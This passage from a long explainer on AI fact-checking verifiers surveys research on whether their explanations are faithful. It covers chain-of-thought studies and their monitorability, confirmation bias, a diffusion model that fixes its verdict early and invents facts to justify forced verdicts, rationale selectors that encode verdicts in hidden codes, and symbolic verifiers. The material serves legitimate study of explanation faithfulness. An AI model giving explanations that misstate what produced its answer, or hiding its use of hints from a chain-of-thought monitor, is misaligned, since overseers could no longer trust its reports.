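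Neither outcome of the test is conclusive. If the answer survives a deletion, the model may have another way to reach it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is removed. The model could have both used the step and memorized the fact. Similarly, a verifier might refute a claim if either the figures or the wording suggests it is false.

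If the answer changes when the reasoning is altered, the text had an effect, though perhaps not through its meaning. Lanham and colleagues tested whether meaning mattered by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy, and by paraphrasing it, which made little difference. So for this model, the benefit probably came from the content of the reasoning.

Larger models also produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, probably because they could do more without writing anything down. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports one way to make the answer depend more on the written reasoning. When a model split a question into sub-questions and answered those, corrupting the text changed its final answer much more often than with an ordinary chain of thought. Many fact-checkers break claims into sub-questions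 too, but the experiment didn't test any of them.

### Confirmation bias

A model may also begin with only a preference for one answer, which then affects what it writes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied this in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first asked each model to answer multiple-choice questions directly, and took the probabilities of its answers as its prior belief, B. They then had it reason first, and split the process into two stages, where Q is the question, R the reasoning and A the answer:

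P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

The belief appears in both factors. It can bias the reasoning, and it can also affect what the model does with the reasoning afterwards.

They measured the strength of a belief by its entropy, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means no preference. For a verifier with two verdicts, an initial probability of 0.95 for "refuted" gives an entropy of 0.29, and 0.55 gives 0.99.

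On commonsense questions, when Mistral-7B's confidence in its first answer was high, its reasoning was shorter, included fewer arguments against the other options, and supported that answer more often. When it was confident but wrong, most of its errors came from the first stage, where it generated reasoning for the wrong answer. Its answers changed more when its confidence was low. These are correlations, and an easy question could produce both a confident first answer and a short explanation.

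In one comparison, Wan and colleagues tested reasoning with and without the relevant facts, which resembles giving a verifier its evidence. They expected reasoning to help more when the facts were supplied, because there would be less room for prior belief. On one dataset, this held for two of the three models. Reasoning improved Mistral's accuracy by 7.4 points with the facts and 3.5 without them, and Llama 3's by 5.7 with them and 2.6 without. OLMo 2 gained less with the facts (2.6 points) than without them (3.5).

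### A fact verifier that fills in its verdict first

All of these experiments used exam questions, puzzles or commonsense tests, so they apply to fact-checking only by analogy. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) is closer to fact-checking because it tested how language models judge sources. The models' judgments depended on whether a source described a plausible methodology, but hardly at all on whether its statistics were possible. Four models had this weakness with and without step-by-step reasoning, so the reasoning neither introduced nor corrected it.

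In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier tests fact verification directly using LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, but LLaDA starts with an output of all blanks and fills them in one at a time, beginning wherever it is most confident. This makes it possible to see when the model reaches a verdict. Devasier gave it claims and their accompanying evidence from the AVeriTeC dataset, and asked for a verdict of true or false and a justification of about 48 tokens (roughly 35 words).

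LLaDA filled in the verdict within the first few steps, long before it finished the justification, even when the instructions asked for the justification first. Its accuracy was 86.2% when the verdict came first in the output and 89.0% when the justification came first.

Devasier then made it wait, by keeping the verdict blank until LLaDA had filled in a given share of the rest:

| Share filled in before the verdict | Accuracy |
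|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The shortest delay didn't hurt performance, probably because the first tokens were mostly punctuation and field names required by the output format, but the longer delays hurt it a lot. LLaDA's best guess for the blank verdict is visible at every step. It was often right at first, then changed as the justification grew, which Devasier calls "refinement drift". Judging by the accuracy for each label in a later experiment, about 71% of the claims were refuted, so with the longest delay LLaDA did about as well as a program that always answers "refuted".

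#### Can the verdict come first and still depend on the text?

Two further experiments tested how the verdict and the justification influence each other. In one, Devasier fixed a wrong verdict and let LLaDA write the justification. Another language model classified 44% of the justifications as contradicting the verdict and 56% as rationalizing it, through faulty logic (37%), invented facts (13%) or some other failure (6%). For example, LLaDA was forced to reject the true claim that the Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. The evidence confirmed that she had joined the Court but gave no date, and LLaDA wrote that the real date was 26 September.

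In the other experiment, Devasier masked words such as "true" and "refuted" that would give away the verdict, then supplied these justifications and left only the verdict blank. LLaDA's accuracy was 57.3% with these justifications and 97.1% with the ones people had written for AVeriTeC.

The size of this gap is hard to interpret. The human justifications still contained words such as "hoax" and "fake news", which make the verdict easy to guess. LLaDA also tended to answer "refuted" whatever it read. With the corrupted justifications, it gave that answer for 82.8% of the supported claims and 73.4% of the refuted ones. A fixed habit would not explain why it answered "refuted" more often for supported claims, so the misleading justifications must also have led it to wrong verdicts.

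The last experiment shows only that LLaDA changes its verdict when an existing justification is changed. This is consistent with LLaDA producing its verdict before it writes the justification. In an ordinary run, the justification is still mostly blank when LLaDA fills in the verdict, so the finished text can't have caused the verdict.

When LLaDA is forced to delay its verdict, the justification does help produce that verdict. This makes the justification closer to a faithful explanation, but the verdicts are worse because LLaDA relies on errors in its short justifications. Developers who force a verifier to base its verdict on its written reasoning may therefore lose accuracy if that reasoning is less reliable than the model's initial verdict.

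It is unclear how far these results extend to other verifiers. Devasier tested one diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, ran each experiment once, supplied good evidence and allowed only two verdicts. Unlike a diffusion model, an ordinary language model can't fill in its verdict before writing the reasoning that precedes it, though it may be just as settled internally. Devasier also kept the justification to 35 words because longer ones tended to state the verdict outright. That leaves little room for working anything out, so the results have little bearing on models that reason for several pages.

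### What a faithful chain of thought would require

Barez and colleagues set out four requirements that a chain of thought should meet to count as a faithful explanation. The examples here apply them to a verifier that refutes the unemployment claim.

| Requirement | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a step affects the conclusion | The verdict stays "refuted" when "46%" becomes "100%" in the reasoning |
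| Causal dependence | The conclusion results from the stated reasoning | The word "doubled" produced the verdict |
| Completeness | The reasoning includes every critical cause | It leaves out an old article that the model remembered |
| Soundness | The steps follow the standards of correct reasoning | It treats a rise from 4.1% to 6.0% as a doubling |

A complete explanation needs to cover only the causes that mattered most, not every internal computation. This partly answers the objection about compressing a parallel process into a few sentences.

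If faithfulness means accurately reporting what produced the verdict, it shouldn't require soundness, because an explanation can accurately report a bad reason. Barez and colleagues seem inconsistent on this. They call soundness "not a strict requirement", since a model can reason incorrectly, but they also include it among four requirements they describe as jointly necessary.

One of the failures they describe is silent error correction, in which a model makes a mistake in its reasoning and then continues as if it hadn't. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) contains a fact-checking example, though it uses the example to illustrate successful reasoning. A small verifier had to decide whether a document that puts the boiling point of water at 212°F supports the claim that water boils at 100°C. It first wrote that 100°C is equivalent to 100°F,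 which would have led to the opposite verdict, but then wrote that 100°C equals 212°F and correctly answered that the document supports the claim.

Problems like this also occur without planted hints or forced errors. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined mathematics solutions that reached the answer through an illogical step. Researchers had confirmed 13 such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model reviewed its own solutions in a separate session, it identified a clearly illogical step in all 13, but it also flagged 40 of the 56 other solutions. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the model could recognize the errors it had failed to mention.

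Barez and colleagues wrote their paper because many researchers take chains of thought at face value. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on the subject, and 21.7% relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's internal computation. An earlier version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), put a similar figure at 24.4%. Their examples include a system for detecting rumours in short videos, which is treated as explainable because it writes out reasons for its classifications. They want people to test chains of thought before presenting them as explanations, but not to stop using them for communication or monitoring.

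### When the model can't do without the text

The main reply to this criticism is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad for memory and planning. METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025).

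Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested this reply on 11 newer models. A simple hint gave the answer directly, while a complex hint encoded it, for instance as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the hint points to C.

All 11 models chose the hinted answer more often with a simple hint than with no hint, even counting only the responses that didn't mention the hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest difference was only 5 points. The models may have been unable to decode these hints silently or less inclined to use them, and the experiment doesn't show which.

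Anthropic's finding that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions doesn't necessarily contradict this reply, because a harder question doesn't make a hint harder to use. Using the hint "The answer is A" requires no reasoning, whether the question is about arithmetic or quantum physics. The reply depends on whether the model needs the text to get from the actual cause to the answer.

Models also differ in how much they need a chain of thought. Dhoot and Hao measured this as a model's accuracy at decoding a hint with a chain of thought, minus its accuracy when it had to answer at once. Most of the models needed a chain of thought to multiply numbers with several digits, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. In this part of the study, no model hid its use of a hint more than 30% of the time on any kind of task, even where it could have decoded the hint without a chain of thought.

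As models improve, they can do more without writing out their reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete a much larger set of tasks with no chain of thought. OpenAI's tests also suggested that its reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its recent tests, though less of it in more powerful models. Davies and Bearman recommend separate tests for different kinds of unfaithfulness, and found that no leading developer publishes results for a full set of these tests.

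### Is checking a claim a lookup or a calculation?

If the reply is right, a verifier's reasoning is more trustworthy on claims the verifier can't judge without writing out the steps. When a sentence in the evidence repeats or contradicts the claim, the verifier only has to find that sentence, and the verdict may be settled before the reasoning starts. The verifier may need written reasoning for a claim about how a city's unemployment compares with the average of its neighbours, adjusted for population, because checking it takes several steps.

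Rao and Callison-Burch looked at which kind is more common in the datasets. They had GPT-4o-mini reason about 30,400 claims from nine datasets, kept the 24,100 cases where its label was correct, and sorted the reasoning into six types. Most of it consisted of finding a matching passage. Combining several pieces of information was much rarer overall, though it occurred in about half the cases from one dataset of news summaries. Step-by-step checking made up at most about 0.9% of the cases in any dataset.

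These figures probably understate how much reasoning the claims require, because discarding the claims that GPT-4o-mini got wrong will have removed many of the harder ones. The study also treats the model's written reasoning as evidence of how it checked each claim, which is the assumption in dispute here. The model may have recognized a fact from memory and then described the passage as a direct match. Still, many of the claims look easy to settle by matching them against the document, and one repeats a sentence from its document word for word.

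Devasier likewise attributes LLaDA's early verdicts to the simplicity of the task, because a model with the right evidence and two labels to choose from has little to work out. Professional fact-checking is often harder. In most of the cases Glockner and colleagues analysed, fact-checkers had to trace a false claim to its source and show what was wrong with it.

A current model needs only one small calculation to check the unemployment claim, which is whether 6.0 is twice 4.1. A model that can multiply long numbers without writing out the steps doesn't need to write this one out either, so even a correct calculation in its reasoning would be weak evidence of how it reached the verdict.

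Dhoot and Hao's subtraction could be applied to verifiers by comparing their accuracy with and without reasoning on each type of claim. Devasier's study makes a rough version of this comparison. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary left-to-right model, judged 69.7% of the AVeriTeC claims correctly when it gave its verdict first and 72.5% when it wrote the justification first, a gain of only 2.8 points. Always answering "refuted" would score about 71%, so it isn't clear that Llama did much checking in either order.

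## Can a verifier be limited to the evidence it shows?

A chain of thought may have no effect on the verdict, because the model can also work directly from the claim and the evidence. A select-then-predict verifier restricts the evidence available for the verdict. A selector reads all the evidence and picks out part of it as a rationale. A predictor then receives only the claim and the rationale, and gives the verdict. The reader is shown the same rationale, and so sees all the evidence the predictor received.

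### Learning what to select

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced this design for beer reviews. To explain a five-star rating for appearance, their system would ideally select "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Nobody had marked the important words in the training reviews, so the system had to learn what to select from the ratings alone. Let zₜ be 1 if the selector picks word t and 0 if it doesn't. Training minimizes this cost:

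cost = (prediction − correct answer)² + λ₁ × Σ zₜ + λ₂ × Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The λ₁ term penalises every selected word. The λ₂ term penalises every switch between selected and unselected text, which favours whole phrases over scattered words.

The same formula works for sentences. Suppose the evidence on the unemployment claim has four sentences. The first gives the 2019 rate, the second gives the 2021 rate, and the other two are irrelevant. Both λs are 0.01, and the predictor gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.9 if its input includes both figures and 0.5 otherwise.

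| Selected sentences | Squared error | Length | Switches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.05 |
| First and second | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| First only | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Selecting the two relevant sentences gives the lowest loss in the table, but finding the best selection is harder in longer texts. Four sentences allow only 16 selections, while a review of 100 words allows about 10³⁰. Each piece of text is also either selected or left out, so a tiny change to the selector's weights usually leaves the selection unchanged, and ordinary training has no gradient to follow. Lei and colleagues therefore sample a few selections at a time and make those with lower loss more likely. This works, but the estimates are noisy. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the system with BERT and trained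 it five times on sentences from film reviews. Its F1 ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 across runs that differed only in their random starting point.

Their own method, FRESH, avoids the problem by training the parts separately:

1. An ordinary classifier learns the task from the full text.
2. An extractor scores each word using that classifier's attention weights or gradients, and keeps the highest-scoring words or passage.
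3. A new classifier learns the task from these extracts alone, and only this classifier gives the verdicts.

FRESH's explanation is the extract, which is all the final classifier reads. Attention weights are a poor guide to what a model relied on, but FRESH doesn't present them as an explanation. The table gives the F1 of the best version of each method.

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' design | FRESH |
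|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Clinical trial results | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Whole film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

### Setting a target length

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, still train the two parts together, but they replace the charge for length with a target. An information bottleneck is a compressed version of an input that keeps what is needed to predict the label and as little else as possible. Here the compressed version is a subset of the sentences, and training minimizes:

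loss = −log q(y | r) + β × Σ KL(pⱼ ‖ π)

The first term is small when the predictor gives the correct verdict y a high probability. In the second term, pⱼ is the probability that the selector picks sentence j, and π is the share of sentences the developer wants it to pick. The KL divergence measures how far pⱼ is from π, and β sets the weight given to that difference.

With π at 0.2, a sentence that the selector picks with probability 1 adds ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 to the sum, and one it picks with probability 0 adds ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. Picking a sentence is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the prediction enough to offset the difference.

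On FEVER, this system had an F1 of 84.7, compared with 89.5 for a BERT model given the full text. Raising π made the system more accurate, but its rationales became longer and agreed less with the ones people had marked. When the selector was also trained on human-marked rationales for a quarter of the training claims, F1 rose to 88.8, nearly matching the full-text model.

### One sentence, without marked rationales

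Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, got closer to full accuracy on FEVER without any marked rationales. They use a single BERT model to choose the rationale and reach the verdict. It judges the claim with each sentence of the document separately, and once with no sentence. A judgment's confidence is the score of its top label, and in use the most confident judgment supplies both the verdict and the rationale.

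During training, the system converts the confidences into weights that add up to 1 and minimizes the weighted sum of the errors. Suppose the model's error is 0.1 when it reads the sentence with the unemployment figures and 1.2 when it reads an irrelevant one. With equal weights the total is 0.65, but with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.21. The model therefore learns to assign high confidence to sentences that lead it to the right verdict. It computes the error for every sentence, so it doesn't need the noisy sampling.

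The model's accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 90.2% for an ordinary BERT model given the whole document. Its overlap F1 with human rationales was 75.6. DeYoung and colleagues defined this score, which counts a selection as a match if the words it shares with a human rationale make up at least half of the words in the two combined. For single sentences, the score mostly measures whether the model picked the same sentence as the annotators. For about one claim in six, the model reached the right verdict from a sentence they hadn't marked. Some of those sentences may also be good evidence, because FEVER's annotators didn't mark everything that could justify a label.

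### The selector has read everything

In all of these designs, unselected text can't reach the predictor, so every claim's rationale is sufficient for its verdict by construction. A deletion test can only estimate whether a rationale is sufficient.

The guarantee covers only the predictor, though. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH doesn't show why it selected a particular rationale or how the final classifier uses it. This matters most when the evidence conflicts. Suppose the official table puts the city's unemployment at 6.0% in 2021 and a campaign leaflet puts it at 8.2%. If the selector passes on only the leaflet, the predictor will reasonably label the 8.2% claim "supported". The reader sees the evidence the predictor received, but doesn't learn that the table existed or why the selector left it out.

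Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this a dominant selector. In their example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it was so short. A selector that associates "Iran" with bad reviews could predict "negative" and pass on only the word "disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would then change the verdict, although neither word appears in the rationale.

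The one-sentence model is easier to inspect, because each sentence's score depends only on that sentence and the claim. A developer could publish all the scores, and readers would see that the table scored slightly lower than the leaflet, but they still wouldn't know what in the leaflet had produced the higher score.

### A verdict hidden in the selection

When the two parts train together, the selector can also learn to signal its own verdict to the predictor through its choice of sentences. In the four-sentence example, it could pick only the first sentence whenever the claim is false and only the last whenever it is true. If the predictor learns this code, it can give "refuted" a probability of 0.9 after seeing the first sentence alone. The loss is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03, which is lower than the 0.04 for selecting both figures. Training would therefore favour the code, and the explanation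 would give the reader only the 2019 unemployment rate, which isn't enough to show that the rate hadn't doubled by 2021.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves a general version of this. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many words as labels, and longer selections are penalized more, then the best solution for a jointly trained pair selects at most one word. Under the definition in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024), a selector leaks the label if knowing that it made the selection changes the label's probability. In the example, the content of the sentence about the 2019 rate leaves the probability of "refuted" at 0.5, but the probability is 0.9 for someone who also knows the code.

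The selector can create a cue to the verdict even when the training data contains none, according to *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025). Commas might be equally common in the evidence for true and false claims, but if the selector picks them only for false claims, the predictor can learn that any comma in the text it reads means the claim is false.

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for such codes by training a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For long film reviews, it guessed correctly 69% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design and 54% for FRESH, where chance is 50%. For news topics, the figures were 41% and 35%, where chance is 25%. They point out that this doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions. The positions could also be related to the decisions because, for example, reviewers put their complaints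 at the end. FRESH's extractor and final classifier can't develop a code together, but the classifier can still learn any pattern in what the extractor tends to keep.

*Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, a master's thesis (Holvoet, 2025), provides stronger evidence from FEVER. It uses Paranjape and colleagues' design, except that the predictor sees only the words the selector picks from the claim as well as from the evidence. Holvoet then penalized the selector for picking any word of the claim. It should be impossible to judge a claim without seeing it, and a BERT model trained on the evidence alone got only 56% of the test verdicts right. The penalized models selected none of the claim and still got about 80% right. An ordinary BERT model given these models' rationales for validation claims was right 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

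For the claim that Papua comprised all of Indonesian New Guinea, one rationale mostly repeated the words "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia". Part of what the selector passed on may have been the claim rather than the verdict. For "Harris Jayaraj is Indian", it picked "Harris", "Jayaraj" and "Indian" out of the evidence, and a predictor could infer from those words both the claim and that the evidence supported it. That wouldn't explain how the model correctly answered "refuted" for the claim that *Wish Upon* did not star Ryan Phillippe, because the selected words included the actor's name but not the word "not".

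The penalty pushed these models towards a code, but some models learned one without it. The unpenalized models selected between 2% and 94% of the claim, depending on the random starting point, and some of those that selected the least still got 75% to 77% of the test verdicts right. Holvoet reduced the problem by penalizing the system when an ordinary BERT model read the same rationale and gave a different answer. With 10% of the text selected, the average gap in accuracy between the system's own predictor and the ordinary model fell from 21 points to 8. But an ordinary model has its own shortcuts. If both models have learned that "did not" means "refuted", both will give that verdict when the rationale consists of only those two words.

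Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order, which they call predict-select-verify. The predictor first judges the full text. The selector then looks for a passage that leads the same predictor to the same verdict, and the system checks that it does. The selector can't influence the verdict, and accuracy doesn't suffer. But the verdict is no longer based only on the passage shown. It came from the full text, and the passage is just one part that would have been enough to produce it. If the predictor refutes the unemployment claim because the claim contains the word "doubled", every sentence in the evidence will pass the check.

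### What the predictor knows without the rationale

A verifier needs the claim, so developers usually leave it fully visible. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) does this for FEVER, for example. The verifier can therefore use wording cues in the claim, which the selector doesn't filter. The F1 of Glockner and colleagues' one-sentence model fell from 90.1 to 65.1 on the symmetric version of FEVER, where a model that reads only the claim gets half the answers right. The ordinary BERT model scored 64.5, so limiting the evidence to one sentence did almost nothing to stop the model from relying on those cues. Training on human-marked sentences raised the score only to 67.8.

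Their model can select "no sentence", which would be the right rationale for a verdict based on the claim's wording, but it rarely did. It may usually have used information from the sentence it selected. It could also be that a claim containing "did not" gets a confident "refuted" next to almost any sentence, and one of those sentences happened to score slightly higher than "no sentence".

A selector also cannot withhold the knowledge stored in a language model's parameters. A developer can measure the effect of that knowledge by running the predictor on the claim with an empty rationale, much as Sun and colleagues compare a model's verdicts with and without evidence. If the verdict stays the same, the system could tell readers that the predictor would have reached it without the displayed passage.

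### Language models as selectors

Most recent versions of the design are for tasks other than fact-checking. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still describes joint training as difficult, because the selector needs guidance from a predictor that is learning from the selector's output. To address this, it has a small model imitate the selections of a larger one. *TEFM* (2026), which works on structured data, can't pass gradients through its language model, so it trains the extractor against a small network that imitates the language model's predictions. A selection that is sufficient for the small network is sufficient for the language model only if the imitation is good. *Tree-of-Evidence* (2026) searches for a small set of evidence that preserves the model's original behaviour, and keeps a record of the search that people can audit.

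*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) has GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B rank evidence sentences. In one version, the model repeatedly picks the most informative sentence given those it has already picked. A separate verifier could read down this list and stop after a few sentences. The ranking model and the verifier wouldn't have trained together, so they couldn't have developed a code. The ranking model could still choose a verdict first and then pick sentences to match.

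Language models also misquote. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial predictions, reports that 16% to 19% of the passages quoted by two language models could not be found in the trial documents. If a predictor reads whatever the selector quotes, the selector can make up evidence. The easy fix is to have the selector return sentence numbers and let a program copy the text.

### Evidence in more than one place

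The one-sentence model lost almost no accuracy on FEVER, but about 99% of the training claims in that version of the dataset need only one sentence of evidence. None of these experiments measures how much the limit reduces accuracy when the evidence is spread over several documents. The closest experiment uses MultiRC, where every question needs at least two sentences from the same passage.

On these questions, the one-sentence model scored 66.8%, only slightly below the 67.7% for BERT with the whole passage. But one sentence never contains all the evidence for these questions, so the model can't have been answering them properly. The ordinary BERT model probably wasn't either. After the researchers deleted the marked sentences from the passages, it still rejected 82% of the wrong answers, apparently because it found nothing to support them. A version of the one-sentence model that could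 select two sentences almost always selected one. With training on marked rationales, it selected two about half the time, but it gave both the right answer and the complete evidence for only 7% of the questions.

Trying every combination of sentences soon becomes impractical. A set of documents with 100 sentences has 5,050 possible rationales of one or two sentences and 166,750 of up to three.

Conflicting evidence is a bigger problem for the one-sentence model. On whole film reviews, which usually mix praise and criticism, its accuracy was 61%, compared with 90% for BERT with the full review. A sentence of praise in a hostile review is positive when read alone. A claim with good evidence on both sides would cause the same problem, and the system would show the reader only one side.

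Restricting the text doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the selection is good. Paranjape and colleagues trained a BERT model on only the sentences people had marked as evidence, and it scored an F1 of 76.6 on MultiRC, compared with 66.8 with the full passage. Their own system, which had to find the sentences itself, scored 62.1. They first cut long medical articles down to a single passage each by keyword matching, and only 52% of those passages contained the marked evidence. A fact-checker that searches many documents needs a similar first step, and the sentence selector can't recover evidence that step misses.

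Leaving out relevant evidence also hurts accuracy more than including irrelevant evidence. Carton and colleagues found that showing a BERT model only the human-marked sentences in MultiRC raised its accuracy from 68% to 74%. The advantage disappeared once they had removed about 40% of the marked words, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. On FEVER, the selection improved accuracy only if it kept over 90% of the marked words. A developer who wants accurate verdicts should therefore let the selector keep too much, but a longer rationale shows less about what the verdict depended on. A rationale that included all the evidence would still satisfy the guarantee, but it wouldn't show which parts the model had used.

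## Can the explanation itself compute the verdict?

Selecting a rationale controls what the predictor reads, but a neural network still produces the verdict from that text, and the rationale doesn't show how. Some verifiers replace this last step with a fixed procedure, such as a formula or a short program. A model writes the explanation in a form the procedure can read, and the procedure computes the verdict. Anyone with the explanation can repeat the calculation and get the same result.

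### Reading the verdict off a proof

*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) is a verifier of this kind built for FEVER. A language model goes through the claim from left to right and pairs each phrase with a phrase from the evidence. It labels each pair with one of six relations from natural logic, a method of reasoning with ordinary phrases without translating them into formulas.

| Relation | Meaning | Effect on a verdict of "supported" |
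|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The phrases mean the same | None |
| Forward entailment | The claim's phrase follows from the evidence | None |
| Negation | The phrases are exact opposites | Becomes "refuted" |
| Alternation | Both can't be true, as with "novel" and "short story" | Becomes "refuted" |
| Reverse entailment | The evidence is too general to establish the claim's phrase | Becomes "not enough info" |
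| Independence | The phrases are unrelated | Becomes "not enough info" |

An automaton, which is a small set of rules for moving between states, starts at "supported" and applies the relations in order. The state after the last one is the verdict. One claim is that Prague Castle feeds over 1.8 million visitors annually:

| Claim | Evidence | Relation | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prague Castle | Prague Castle | Equivalence | Supported |
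| feeds | attracting | Independence | Not enough info |
| over 1.8 million | over 1.8 million | Equivalence | Not enough info |
| visitors annually | visitors annually | Equivalence | Not enough info |

The automaton reads only the relations, so if the model had labelled "feeds" and "attracting" as equivalent, the verdict would have been "supported". A reader could have found the mistake in the second row.

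The design didn't reduce accuracy. ProoFVer labelled 79.3% of FEVER's test claims correctly, compared with 76.0% for CorefBERT, a neural classifier that used the same search results. With a different search method, ProoFVer was about as accurate as the best competing system (79.5% against 79.2%).

Krishna and colleagues also compared the evidence phrases in the proofs, leaving out the equivalent ones, with human rationales, the words people considered decisive. On 300 claims, ProoFVer's token F-score (F1 computed word by word) was 93.28, while the best attention-based baseline, CorefBERT, scored 87.61. These scores measure agreement with people, not faithfulness. ProoFVer also had an advantage, because its training proofs and the human rationales both drew on records of which words FEVER's annotators had changed to create each claim.

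In another test, 15 people tried to predict the system's verdict. They were right 81.7% of the time when they saw the proof and 69.4% when they saw only the retrieved evidence. None of them knew the automaton's rules, which would have let them work out every verdict from the relations.

### Running a program

Natural logic compares phrases, so it suits claims that closely resemble their evidence. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, split complicated claims into steps instead. For the claim that both James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were born in Canada, a language model writes this program:

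1. Verify that James Cameron was born in Canada.
2. Ask who directed *Interstellar*.
3. Verify that the person named in step 2 was born in Canada.
4. Return "true" if steps 1 and 3 are both true, and otherwise "false".

Ordinary code carries out step 4, so the verdict must follow from the earlier results. But one model wrote the program, and another, FLAN-T5, answers the first three steps. Each "verify" step is itself a small fact-check, and FLAN-T5 could base its answer on the evidence, on memory or on a cue in the wording. If the program's only step were "verify the whole claim", the verdict would still follow from the result of that step, but the program would not explain how FLAN-T5 reached it.

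The programs helped most with long chains of reasoning. On HoVer claims that need four facts, FLAN-T5's macro-F1 rose from 58.1 when it classified the claim directly to 66.8 with programs. On claims that need two facts, it rose only from 73.7 to 75.7. Each program-based verdict was a majority vote over five programs, so a complete explanation would have to include all five. A reader who saw only one might see a program whose verdict differed from the final one.

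### Adding up arguments

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, have a model write one argument for a claim and one against it, and score each from 0 to 1. The claim also has a starting score. A formula then gives the claim's final score:

- If the support is stronger: final = start + (1 − start) × (support − attack)
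- If the attack is stronger: final = start − start × (attack − support)

The verdict is "true" if the final score is above 0.5. In a larger version, each argument has its own supporter and attacker, and the formula first adjusts the arguments' scores in the same way.

In one example, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain has a support score of 0.85 and an attack score of 0.70. If the claim started at a neutral 0.5, its final score would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The paper reports 0.75, so by this formula the claim started at about 0.71. That starting score is the model's own confidence in the claim, and it would have produced the verdict "true" without any arguments. To change the verdict, the attack would have had to score about 0.3 higher than the support.

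This also happens outside the example. The researchers tested the smaller version with both kinds of starting score, in 22 combinations of model and dataset. In 21 of them, accuracy was higher when the claim started at the model's own confidence than when it started at 0.5. For GPT-4o on medical claims, accuracy was 83% with the model's confidence and 74% with 0.5. When GPT-3.5 supplied its own confidence, adding the arguments left its accuracy unchanged on all three datasets, so the arguments may have changed few of its verdicts. Starting at 0.5 lets the arguments determine the verdict, but usually makes the verdicts less accurate.

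A successor, *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), trains models to write the arguments and adds "uncertain" as a third verdict. By contrast, *ART*, another system that builds trees of arguments, has a language model judge which of two arguments is stronger. Readers can inspect the tree, but they can't see how the model reached its decision at each branch, just as they can't with an ordinary verdict.

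### Repairing contradictory beliefs

In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that a model's answers can contradict each other. When they asked a model separately about giraffes and spiders, it answered that both give live birth, with more confidence about spiders. Their system, REFLEX (unrelated to the fact-checking system of that name), prompts the model for reasons for each possible answer, then for reasons for those reasons. It also prompts the model to judge whether each statement is true and each inference holds. A "belief" here is just a statement to which the model answers yes.

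A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of rules, then makes the beliefs consistent at the lowest cost. Reversing a belief or breaking a rule costs as much as the model's confidence in it. Suppose a model holds the following about a city's unemployment:

| Statement or rule | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The rate rose from 4.1% to 6.0% | 0.90 |
| If it rose from 4.1% to 6.0%, it did not double | 0.80 |
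| The rate doubled | 0.60 |

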